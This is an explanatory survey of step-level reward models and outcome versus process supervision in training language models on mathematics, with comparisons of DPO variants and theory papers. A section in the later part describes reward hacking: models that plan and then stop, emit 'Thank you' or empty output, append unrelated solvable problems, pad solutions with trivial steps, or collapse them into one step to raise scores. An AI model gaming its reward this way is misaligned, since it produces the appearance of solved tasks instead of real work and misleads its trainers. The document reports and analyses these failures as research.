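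| 1 | Correct: five steps at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Wrong: two steps at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Correct: twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Wrong: ten steps at 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Correct: nine steps at 0.99, one unusual step at 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The mean gets pair 1 wrong because nine easy steps outweigh the bad one. The product gets pair 2 wrong because it falls with every extra step. The minimum gets pair 3 wrong because it depends on a single score, which was too low. The geometric mean removes the product's bias against long responses, but it gets pair 1 wrong, as the mean does.

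If each score were the accurate probability that its step is valid given that all earlier steps are, the product would be the probability that every step is valid. The product's choice in pair 2 would then be reasonable, since twenty steps with a 5% risk each contain at least one error 64% of the time. In practice, few step scores are that accurate, and the product magnifies small inaccuracies. Raising the twenty scores from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the product from 0.36 to 0.82. The minimum is an upper limit on the probability that every step is valid, while the mean instead estimates the share of valid steps.

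### An omission that no rule can detect

Suppose a wrong response omits a case but each of its steps scores 0.95, while each step of a correct response of the same length scores 0.9. The response from earlier that solves x² = 4x for positive and negative x, and forgets zero, could get such scores. Let F be any aggregation rule that never falls when a step score rises. For three steps,

F(0.95, 0.95, 0.95) ≥ F(0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

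So F cannot rank the correct response higher. The same holds for any number of steps and for every rule in the table above. A rule that sometimes rewarded lower step scores could reverse the ranking of this pair, but it would also reward real mistakes.

The missing information must come from another source, such as a verdict on the answer line that takes the whole response into account or a separate score for completeness. If a reader scored the two responses 0.1 and 0.9 for completeness, taking the minimum of each response's scores would rank them correctly.

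### What preference optimization compares

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a response y to a problem x, let

ℓ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference copy. Given a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises −log σ(β(ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻))), where β controls how far the model may move from the reference. This makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻.

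The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so DPO pushes down every step of the rejected response, including correct ones. If the two responses begin with identical steps, the terms for those steps cancel and the model is not penalised for them, but the terms do not cancel when the responses express the same correct idea in different words.

Step-DPO avoids this by comparing single steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finding the first wrong step in a response and pairing it with a correct next step from the same prefix. The loss is the same as in DPO, but it applies only to those two steps. Later steps are not compared, so the method assumes that the model can finish the solution from the correct step. That assumption fails when the step is valid but does not help solve the problem. And if the checker finds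 no wrong step in the response that forgets zero, Step-DPO cannot build a pair, so the model learns nothing from that response.

Xu's team instead keeps both whole responses and weights each step. If step i has score rᵢ, its weight is proportional to e^(γrᵢ) in the preferred response and to e^(−γrᵢ) in the rejected one, and the weights in each response sum to 1. High-scoring steps in the preferred response and low-scoring steps in the rejected one therefore count most. As γ approaches zero, the weights become equal and the method reduces to DPO, apart from a factor for the number of steps. When γ is very large, a single step in each response gets nearly all the weight, much as in Step-DPO.

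The main experiments used γ = 0.5, which changes DPO only modestly. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible ratio between two weights in the same response is e^0.5, or about 1.65. In a rejected response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets 43% of the weight instead of 33%, so the model still learns to avoid the two good steps.

| Method | What it compares | What it assumes about later steps |
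|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two whole responses | The label covers them, and every step shares the credit or blame |
| Step-DPO | A correct and a wrong next step from one prefix | The model can finish from the correct step |
| Full-Step-DPO | Two whole responses, with a weight for each step | The step scores predict how the response will end |

Xu and colleagues trained their process reward model without rollouts. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step by whether its solution reached the correct final answer. The step scores therefore predict whether the final answer is correct and don't directly measure whether the step is valid. To choose training pairs, the team averaged the step scores in each solution, then paired high-scoring solutions that had correct answers with low-scoring solutions that had wrong ones. The mean could not reverse a pair, because the final answer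 had already decided which solution was better. To pick the best of several responses at test time, when no answer key is available, the team used the minimum step score.

These are the shares of right final answers on MATH, the collection of competition problems:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
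| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Full-Step-DPO came first each time, beating Step-DPO by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The two methods also used different training pairs, so the weights may not explain the whole lead. The fall to 20% looks like unstable training, which makes DPO a weak baseline here. All four models are old and small by current standards, and the test checks only final answers.

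### Why changes in success probability add up to the outcome

Some step scores do add up to a correct ranking of whole responses. As before, let qₜ be the probability that a particular completer reaches the right final answer after the first t steps. Let q₀ be its chance from the bare problem. When the response is complete, qₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reward each step with the change it makes, rₜ = qₜ − qₜ₋₁. Then

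r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = (q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (qₙ − qₙ₋₁) = qₙ − q₀.

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. All responses to the same problem share q₀, so a response with a correct answer totals exactly 1 more than one with a wrong answer, regardless of length.

The same reward ranks next steps correctly for that completer. Two candidates from one prefix share qₜ₋₁, so the one with the larger reward also has the larger qₜ. Because qₜ₋₁ is also the average of qₜ over the next steps the completer might write, rₜ is the step's *advantage*, or how much better the step is than an average one from the same prefix.

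In the bakery solution, the rollouts gave success rates of 8/8, 8/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 0/8. If the completer always solves the bare problem, the six rewards are 0, 0, −5/8, −2/8, 0 and −1/8, which add up to −1. The bad subtraction receives the largest penalty, −5/8. Adding the success rates instead would give 2.625, which is higher than the maximum of 2 for a correct two-step solution.

The total can be correct even when the intermediate estimates are wrong. If the true rate after step 3 were 1/8 instead of 3/8, step 3 should lose 7/8 and step 4 should lose nothing, but the total would still be −1. Overestimating the rate after one step makes the next step look worse by the same amount, so the signal can be response-reliable and still assign loss to the wrong step. The outcome here also depends only on the final answer, so response C gets full credit even though it adds where it should multiply.

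### Why advantage works and success probability can fail

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this result for *policies*, which are rules for choosing the next step. A language model is one example. If the advantages of any policy μ serve as step rewards, the average total that another policy π collects equals π's average outcome minus μ's. Since μ's outcome is fixed, the policy with the highest total also has the best outcome. This holds even if μ is weak, and approximately if the advantages are only estimates. The paper also proves that success probabilities lack this property. In one constructed task, the policy that maximises their sum falls short of the best possible outcome by at least a third of the full reward.

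For example, an agent might have two ways to deliver a file. Route A always works if the agent takes the right second step, but the completer takes that step only 10% of the time. Route B depends on a service that works 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. The completer chooses each route half the time, so its overall chance of success is 35%.

| Plan | Success probability after step 1 | Success probability after step 2 | Sum of probabilities | Sum of changes |
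|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A with the right second step | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| Route B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

The sum of probabilities ranks Route B, which succeeds 60% of the time, above Route A, which always succeeds. The sum of changes ranks them correctly, and the totals differ by 0.4, exactly the difference in their chances of success. But the theorem concerns totals over a whole run. The first step of Route A has an advantage of −0.25, so an agent that considered one step at a time would never take it.

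### Can outcome labels replace step labels?

If step rewards add up to the outcome, it may be possible to recover them from outcomes alone. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues shows when this works. The learner has a fixed set of runs, each labelled only with its total reward. It searches a given class of step-reward functions for the one whose sums best match the totals, then trains on those rewards as if someone had labelled every step. For any policy π, the error in its estimated average outcome is at most on the order of

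H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of runs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures *coverage*, the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Learning from step labels also requires coverage, so under these conditions learning from outcome labels requires more runs by at most a factor polynomial in H.

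Because of shared states, errors in step rewards that cancel in the data still cancel when a new policy combines the steps differently. Suppose two beginnings lead to the same state and two endings continue from it. If the estimated totals are right for all four combinations, both beginnings must have the same error, and both endings must have the opposite error. The errors then cancel in any new combination too. The proof extends this idea to noisy data and many steps.

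The argument applies poorly to language models. In ordinary text generation the state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia's team points out that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of whole responses. Suppose the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps, and π always makes the right choice. C is 2 if the state leaves out earlier choices, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if it includes them. The bound becomes so large for both kinds of label that a developer can learn little about either from it.

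A few months later, the same three researchers and others published a result that seems to point the other way. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step tasks in which outcome labels are exponentially worse than step labels. The learner chooses what to try, and each step's reward depends on d numbers through a simple formula. A learner that sees the reward after every step can come within ε of the best result in on the order of d²/ε² attempts, but with only the total reward, any method needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. The total hides the formula that the step rewards reveal, so learning from it is like searching for the one small region where an otherwise flat payoff changes.

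The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. The first theorem assumes that the data already cover the states and actions that matter, whereas an online learner has to find them, and the simple formula for step rewards makes that search quick. Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome labels are enough online if the task has bounded *coverability*, meaning that a single distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well. The number of attempts then grows only polynomially. But the learner has to revise its step rewards and its exploration together, because if it fits the rewards first and then explores using that fit, it may get stuck where it collects no useful data.

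Both papers also assume that the outcome is a *sum* of step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove that, for sums, having only outcome labels introduces one extra factor of H that no method can avoid. If the outcome is instead 1 only when every step succeeds, the number of runs needed can grow as 2ᴴ, even with good coverage.

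A combination lock illustrates the second result. If it has 20 two-way switches and the attempts are random, almost every outcome is "still locked", which tells us almost nothing about any single switch. If each switch were marked right or wrong, one attempt would be enough to find the code. With 20 steps, the paper's bound implies that at least 262,144 runs are needed to bring the average shortfall below one eighth.

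| Result | Data | How steps determine the outcome | Extra cost of outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed, with good coverage | Sum | At most polynomial in the number of steps |
| Chen and colleagues, first result | Chosen by the learner, with bounded coverability | Sum | At most polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues, second result | Chosen by the learner, without that bound | Sum | Exponential in d, even with two steps |
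| Ren and Xie, first result | Fixed, with good coverage | Sum | One factor of the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, second result | Fixed, with good coverage | Every step must succeed | Up to exponential in the number of steps |

Requiring a fully correct solution is most like the last row, because one failed necessary step makes the whole solution fail. The exponential scaling is a worst case, though. A model that already gets 90% of steps right, with independent errors, completes 12% of 20-step solutions without a mistake, so its outcomes are far more informative than those of random attempts at a lock.

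### Who will finish the solution?

In the file example, Route A is the better first step only if the agent finishing the solution has more than a 60% chance of getting the second step right. The completer is below that threshold, so it should start with Route B, while an agent that reliably takes the right second step should start with Route A. A preference between two partial solutions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who will finish them. Nikulkov makes the same point about scores for unfinished responses, which estimate how the response will turn out, not how good the text is so far.

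People who label partial solutions have to guess how the agent will finish them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A person who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, but a car trained on that preference may go off the cliff if it drives imperfectly. The paper models a labeller's choice with the usual logistic formula, but scores each path by the sum of its advantages under the policy that the labeller believes the agent will follow.

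In this theory, the ideal belief is the one whose labels produce the best trained policy. Suppose a labeller's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless labels, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount applied to each later reward. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 0.1 can lead to a loss of up to 1.

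Dandekar's team tested this in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and simulated labellers assumed a rate that could be wrong. These are the average returns, where higher is better:

| Rate the labeller assumes | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
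| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an actual rate of 10%, where assuming perfect control did better. Larger errors in the assumption did not always give worse results either, so the grid supports the general idea more strongly than it supports any precise rule.

A study with people showed that such beliefs affect real labels. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had first watched the car crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had first watched it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no introductory video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues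 recommend showing labellers typical behaviour from the current model before they judge. For rollout labels, the equivalent would be to use the model in training as the completer and update the labels as it improves.

*Regret* also accounts for the person or model who finishes. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, define it as the value of the best possible continuation from a prefix, minus the value of taking a given step and then continuing as a particular policy would. If we ignore the paper's penalty for moving away from a reference model, the best value at the start of the file task is 1. If the weak completer finishes, the regret is 0.9 for Route A and 0.4 for Route B. If an expert finishes, the regret for Route A falls to 0, and the preference switches from Route B to Route A.

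The RePO training method scores a step partly by the steps that follow it. One term compares the step's probability under the trained model and the reference model, as DPO does. A second term compares the probability of the later steps under the trained model and under the model that wrote them. RePO beat DPO on most of the mathematics tests. On MATH, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 65.5%, compared with 56.7% for DPO, although another method, KTO, reached 67.4%.

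The main experiments used pairs of whole responses, so they don't directly test preferences between partial solutions. In a further experiment that comes closer, Kim's team removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from successful solutions and added pairs that preferred the complete version. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on school word problems from 72.6% to 77.7% under DPO, but left it at about 80% under RePO. Kim and colleagues conclude that their score already favours finished solutions, whereas DPO needs extra data to do so.

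### Combining partial and complete preferences

Planning a delivery route is a useful test of both kinds of preference because a program can measure partial and complete solutions exactly. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. In *APO2CS*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that builds this route one city at a time.

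The network learns from pairs of complete tours, compared by length, and from pairs of shorter segments. To make the segments, the team cuts each tour after every fixed number of moves, then compares the first segment of one tour with the first segment of another, the second with the second, and so on. The training loss is a weighted sum, with weight 1 − η on the loss for complete tours and η on the loss for segments. Pairs of either kind count for more when their lengths differ more.

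These are the average amounts by which the tours exceeded near-optimal ones:

| Training signal | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Segments only | 23.57% | 29.50% |
| Complete tours only | 0.33% | 0.36% |
| Both | 0.14% | 0.10% |

Segments alone are a poor guide because a short segment can leave long moves for later. For example, suppose a tour starts at 0 on a straight road with cities at positions 0, 1, −2 and 5. The first move has length 1 if it goes to 1 and length 2 if it goes to −2, so a comparison of first moves favours 1. But the tour 0, 1, −2, 5, 0 has length 16, while 0, −2, 1, 5, 0 has length 14. The segment comparison counts the length of the first move but not the detour it causes. Later segments can also start in different cities with different places left to visit, so they are not choices from the same prefix, and the segment signal is not step-reliable in the sense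 defined above.

Even so, training on segments as well as complete tours removed more than half of the remaining excess. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed feedback that segments provide during construction, while complete tours keep the training aimed at total length. Ordinary labels, which record only which complete tour is shorter, left an excess of 0.51% for 50 cities and 0.59% for 100. Giving larger differences in length more weight reduced these to 0.33% and 0.36%.

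Tours suit this combination well because their length can be computed exactly and the construction rules prevent the network from leaving out a city. The verdict on the whole solution therefore has none of the errors that a verifier makes when checking a proof.

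## What models learn when step scores are the reward

A verifier's flaws matter more in reinforcement learning than in grading, because training over thousands of responses tends to reinforce any easy way to raise the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. The experiments that show how step scores encourage it used small Qwen models on school and competition mathematics, and their accuracy figures are now dated. The failures are more informative than the figures because many result from the reward formula, so a stronger model would not necessarily avoid them.

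### Planning without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. They scored each step with a process reward model trained on human step labels that OpenAI collected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Under that rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30% from 39.5% before training.

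One nine-step response from the training run shows why. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out.

| Step | Kind | Score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit under a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
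| 5 | Solving, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving, correct | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes a step more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if its credit is negative, so summing encourages all the planning and discourages all the solving, including the two correct steps. This example leaves out the average reward of other responses, which real training subtracts. The model learned to plan and then stop. When asked to compute a trigonometric sum, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number.

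Cheng's team gives credit for the minimum instead. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to w receives that score and every later step receives zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, while the later ones cannot change the minimum. To keep the usual training code, the team multiplies each score rᵢ by

e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

and then sums as before. As T approaches zero, only the lowest score survives. The table uses T = 1, and the main experiments used 0.1. All nine steps now become less likely, the first wrong one most of all, and the credit no longer grows with the length of the response.

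With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 48.3% on the five tests (the paper prints 49.3%, but its five scores give the lower figure). Training on final answers alone gave the same average, but training on step rewards reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many updates. Around update 270, however, the share of right answers fell sharply while the step reward kept rising, and something similar happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

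By then the model was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even when nothing followed. Using the minimum step score as the reward makes this worse in one respect, because the safest way to avoid a low minimum is to attempt nothing difficult.

Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, although most of the gain came from nine more correct answers on a single 40-question test. Training still collapsed in a run that used known answers but doubled the step rewards. At update 361, some responses began to fill with repetition, which the answer check could not catch because their answers were right, and training collapsed by update 365.

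### Which reward caused which failure

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards built from the same verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model that explains and judges each step before giving a final yes or no. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses (16 in this case), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

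| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| The final verdict, with no check on format | Append a problem it could already solve |
| 40% share of correct steps, 60% final verdict | Split simple operations into many steps |
| The final verdict, applied only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it | Write ever more steps |
| 80% final verdict, 20% step verdicts divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

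In one example of the first failure, the model had to find how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, which was not part of the problem. The verifier gave the response full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A verifier that gave only a final verdict, without judging steps, failed in the same way after about 400 updates, so checking steps was not the cause. Rahman's team stopped the failure by requiring a single answer and rejecting any text after it.

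The second failure, in which the model takes more steps to reach the same answer, does come from the step reward. One problem asks for the sum of the bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model reached the correct answer, 70, in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. Rewriting 17 in base b as b + 7 went from one step to three.

The formula rewards this padding. A wrong solution with five correct steps out of ten gets 0.4 × 5/10 = 0.20. Adding 30 trivial true steps raises that to 0.4 × 35/40 = 0.35. GRPO can also magnify tiny differences. Suppose the verifier accepts all 16 answers, and half the responses have a total reward of 0.98 while the other half have 1.00. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into −1 and +1, the same values that training on answers alone would produce if half the answers were wrong.

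The one-step solutions come from the opposite incentive. A correct solution written as one step gets a reward of 1 for that step, while each step of a correct ten-step solution gets 0.1. Cheng and colleagues produced the same behaviour with a different formula, which subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a two-step response with a total reward of 0.8 ends up with 0.6, while an eight-step response with the same total ends up with 0. Their model stopped writing the blank lines that marked the end of a step.

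### Would a perfect step scorer have helped?

One can tell bad scoring from a bad formula by asking whether the hacked responses would still have earned more reward if every step had been labelled correctly.

Padding would persist even with a perfect scorer, which would approve all the extra steps because they were true. Planning without solving would remain too. The scores in the nine-step example were already positive for sound steps and negative for wrong ones, and the problem came from summing them. Perfect verdicts would also leave the incentive to merge a solution into one step, but they would reward only correct one-step solutions, whereas Rahman's verifier usually approved the opening of a merged step whatever came later.

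By contrast, a verifier that reliably judged the assigned problem would have rejected the appended matrix problem. The growth in steps under the third reward also depended on the verifier's mistakes, because it detected few errors in very long solutions.

"Thank you" is harder to classify. It contains no invalid inference, so a perfect judge of local validity would find no error in it. A perfect judge of the chance of success would give it zero, provided that the judge knew the response had ended. Its score therefore depends more on how a correct step is defined than on how accurate the scorer is. The same is true of repetition, since a true statement remains true when it is repeated. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), models trained on two other kinds of step scorer wrote longer and more repetitive responses as their reward rose and their accuracy fell.

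*VeriGate* describes a clearer case of an inaccurate scorer, in which a model was trained to maximise the product of one process reward model's step scores. On a set of hard problems, this model's responses averaged 0.51 under that scorer but 0.03 under another, and under 2% of the answers were right. The model had learned to write steps that one particular scorer rated highly. A better scorer would have helped with that, but not with the padding.

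### Making step rewards add up to a predicted outcome

Zhang and colleagues designed step rewards that add up to log S, where S is the predicted chance of a right answer. Let h(t) be the predicted chance that step t is the first to put the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. As in the earlier formula for long tasks, S is the product of 1 − h(t) over all the steps. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If a three-step response has h values of 5%, 50% and 10%, S is 43% and the rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11, so the second step receives most of the penalty.

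A step that is certain to be harmless adds zero to the total reward, and any other step subtracts from it, so padding cannot raise the total. The risk is that a model learns to stop early to avoid further deductions. To prevent this, the scorer has to predict that an unfinished solution will not give the right answer, which Cheng's scorer failed to do with "Thank you". Zhang's team reports stable training without known answers, so the problem apparently did not arise in their runs.

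These rewards depend on the outcome only through the scorer's prediction of it, so that prediction has to be good. The scorer is trained on final-answer labels and on labels for the first wrong step. Zhang's team removed the first-error labels and used the scorer to pick the best of several responses. The share of chosen answers that were right fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, which suggests that the extra candidates gave the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong response. With all the first-error labels included, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% as the number of candidates increased.

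In reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged as follows on six mathematics tests:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% |
| Cheng's minimum, without known answers | 42.2% |
| Known answers alone | 43.7% |
| Zhang's step rewards, without known answers | 48.5% |
| Zhang's step rewards and known answers | 49.7% |

Small tests inflate some of these gaps. On one 30-question test, the model trained with Zhang's rewards got 13 answers right and the model trained with the minimum got 8. That difference accounts for 2.8 of the 6.3 points between them. Still, the result is good evidence that step scores can train a model without an answer key when the formula does not reward extra steps.

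### Letting the answer check go first

Where a reliable answer check exists, it makes sense to use it before any predicted outcome. *VeriGate* trains on the answer check alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so *VeriGate* uses the step scores. It does not use them if every answer is right.

Groups with no correct response are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. The rule also prevents the worst kind of mistake, which is for step scores to rank a wrong answer above a right one in the same group.

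The experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct isolate the effect of the rule. These are averages over six tests:

| Training signal | Step scores always on | Step scores only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Each step credited with its own and all later scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Training on answers alone gave 24.8%. Both kinds of step score therefore hurt performance when they were always on and helped when the answer check came first. The second row is *VeriGate*'s own method. Its advertised gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and about 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one test. A GRPO variant that also trained on answers alone reached 26.6%.

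*VeriGate* still sums later scores, the rule that led to collapse in Cheng's experiments, and this can give earlier steps more credit than equally good later ones. Suppose every response in a group has ten steps and every step scores 0.9. The first step receives a credit of 9 and the last receives 0.9. After *VeriGate* subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the first step gets about +1.6 and the last about −1.6. The answer check limits how often this matters. On a hard collection of problems, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got no right answer on 83% of them before training, so training would have relied on the step scores most of the time.

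### Where step rewards helped

The largest advantage for step rewards over answer rewards comes from a very small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the GSM8K school maths problems. Their step reward was the share of a response's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the response had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards, and used GPT-4o to help analyse the reasoning on a sample of 45 problems.

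| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 18 |

The choice of test questions can't explain a ten-point lead on 1,319 problems, though each figure comes from a single training run. Uesato's team had found almost no difference between the two kinds of feedback on the same dataset.

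Several features of this setup favour step rewards. Three quarters of the test problems need only two to four steps, so there are few ways to solve them and the reference solution is a fair guide to the correct steps. The last calculation in the reference usually gives the final answer, so the "steps only" reward includes much of the answer reward. The program compares numbers exactly, so there is no learned scorer whose errors the model could exploit. A model this small often fails, and partial credit can separate a nearly correct solution from a badly wrong one when the answer reward gives both zero.

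Longer problems weaken most of these advantages. Even a simple problem can have two good solutions. To count the pens in 5 boxes that each hold 3 red and 4 blue pens, one can calculate 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 × 7 = 35, or 5 × 3 = 15, 5 × 4 = 20 and 15 + 20 = 35. If the reference uses the first method, a response that uses the second gets credit for only one of its three steps. The number of such alternatives grows with the length of the solution.

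Training on step rewards gave higher accuracy than training on answers, but the reasoning scored worse on three measures. The abstract reports more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length, but the paper's table shows the reverse. Only 10 of the 45 responses were valid, compared with 18 after training on answers. Response lengths differed from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6. Only 64% of steps matched the reference, compared with 77%, even though the reward was for matching steps. The sample is small, but adding a 10% weight for the answer improved all three measures and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

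Rahman and colleagues got good results from a verifier that checks steps but doesn't reward them separately. With the format check in place, the only reward for each response was the verifier's final verdict. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known answers. It led on all six when the team averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The verifier's written explanations seem to matter, because a model trained with a verifier that gave step verdicts without explanations before the final verdict averaged only 44.1%. It is surprising that a fallible verifier beat an answer key. One possible reason is that an answer key rewards lucky answers like response C's, which a verifier that reads the steps may reject, but the experiments don't test this.

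*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, by Xie and colleagues, keeps the answer reward and adds a separate one for each step. For every problem, GPT-5 first compares correct and flawed solutions and writes a checklist of good practices, likely mistakes and optional extras. During training, a second model links each item to the step it concerns. The method then compares the scores of step 1 across all responses to the problem, then those of step 2, and so on. An item that every response satisfies therefore adds nothing. These are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, with the models' long reasoning mode switched off:

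| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers, with the DAPO method | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One checklist score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer plus a checklist score for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The step rewards also reduced a form of reward hacking. A checklist can reward visible effort, such as rechecking a result, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on whole-response scores averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per response on hard competition problems. With step rewards, the average was 14.8. Xie's team classed responses as looping if they repeated themselves or corrected themselves excessively. The looping rate was 48.1% with whole-response scores and 26.5% with step rewards. The untrained model looped even more often, at 56.8%, but almost never by correcting itself.

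Without the comparison across responses, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell to 56.8% and it began to write everything as a single step. This is the third formula to have that result, here likely because every reward on the checklist applies to every token when a response has only one step. Comparing steps across responses is imperfect, since step 3 of one response may serve quite a different purpose from step 3 of another, but it evidently worked well enough on solutions that averaged only two to four steps.

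### When the strategy is wrong

Correcting a step helps only if the solution can succeed once the step is right. In the earlier coin problem, the model applied its largest-coin rule without error, but that rule could not produce 3 + 3.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) trains the choice of strategy separately from its execution. For each of 450 mathematics problems, a model writes eight solutions, each prompted with a different strategy, such as working backwards. A judge model scores every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first stage of training pairs the best of the eight with each of the other seven. The second pairs better and worse solutions that use the same strategy.

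The stages are separate because a pair in which one solution has the better method and the other has fewer mistakes can teach the model the wrong lesson. Suppose one solution correctly adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, while another pairs them off to get 500 × 1,001 but miscalculates the product. Preferring the first rewards a poor method along with careful work, while preferring the second rewards the mistake along with the better method.

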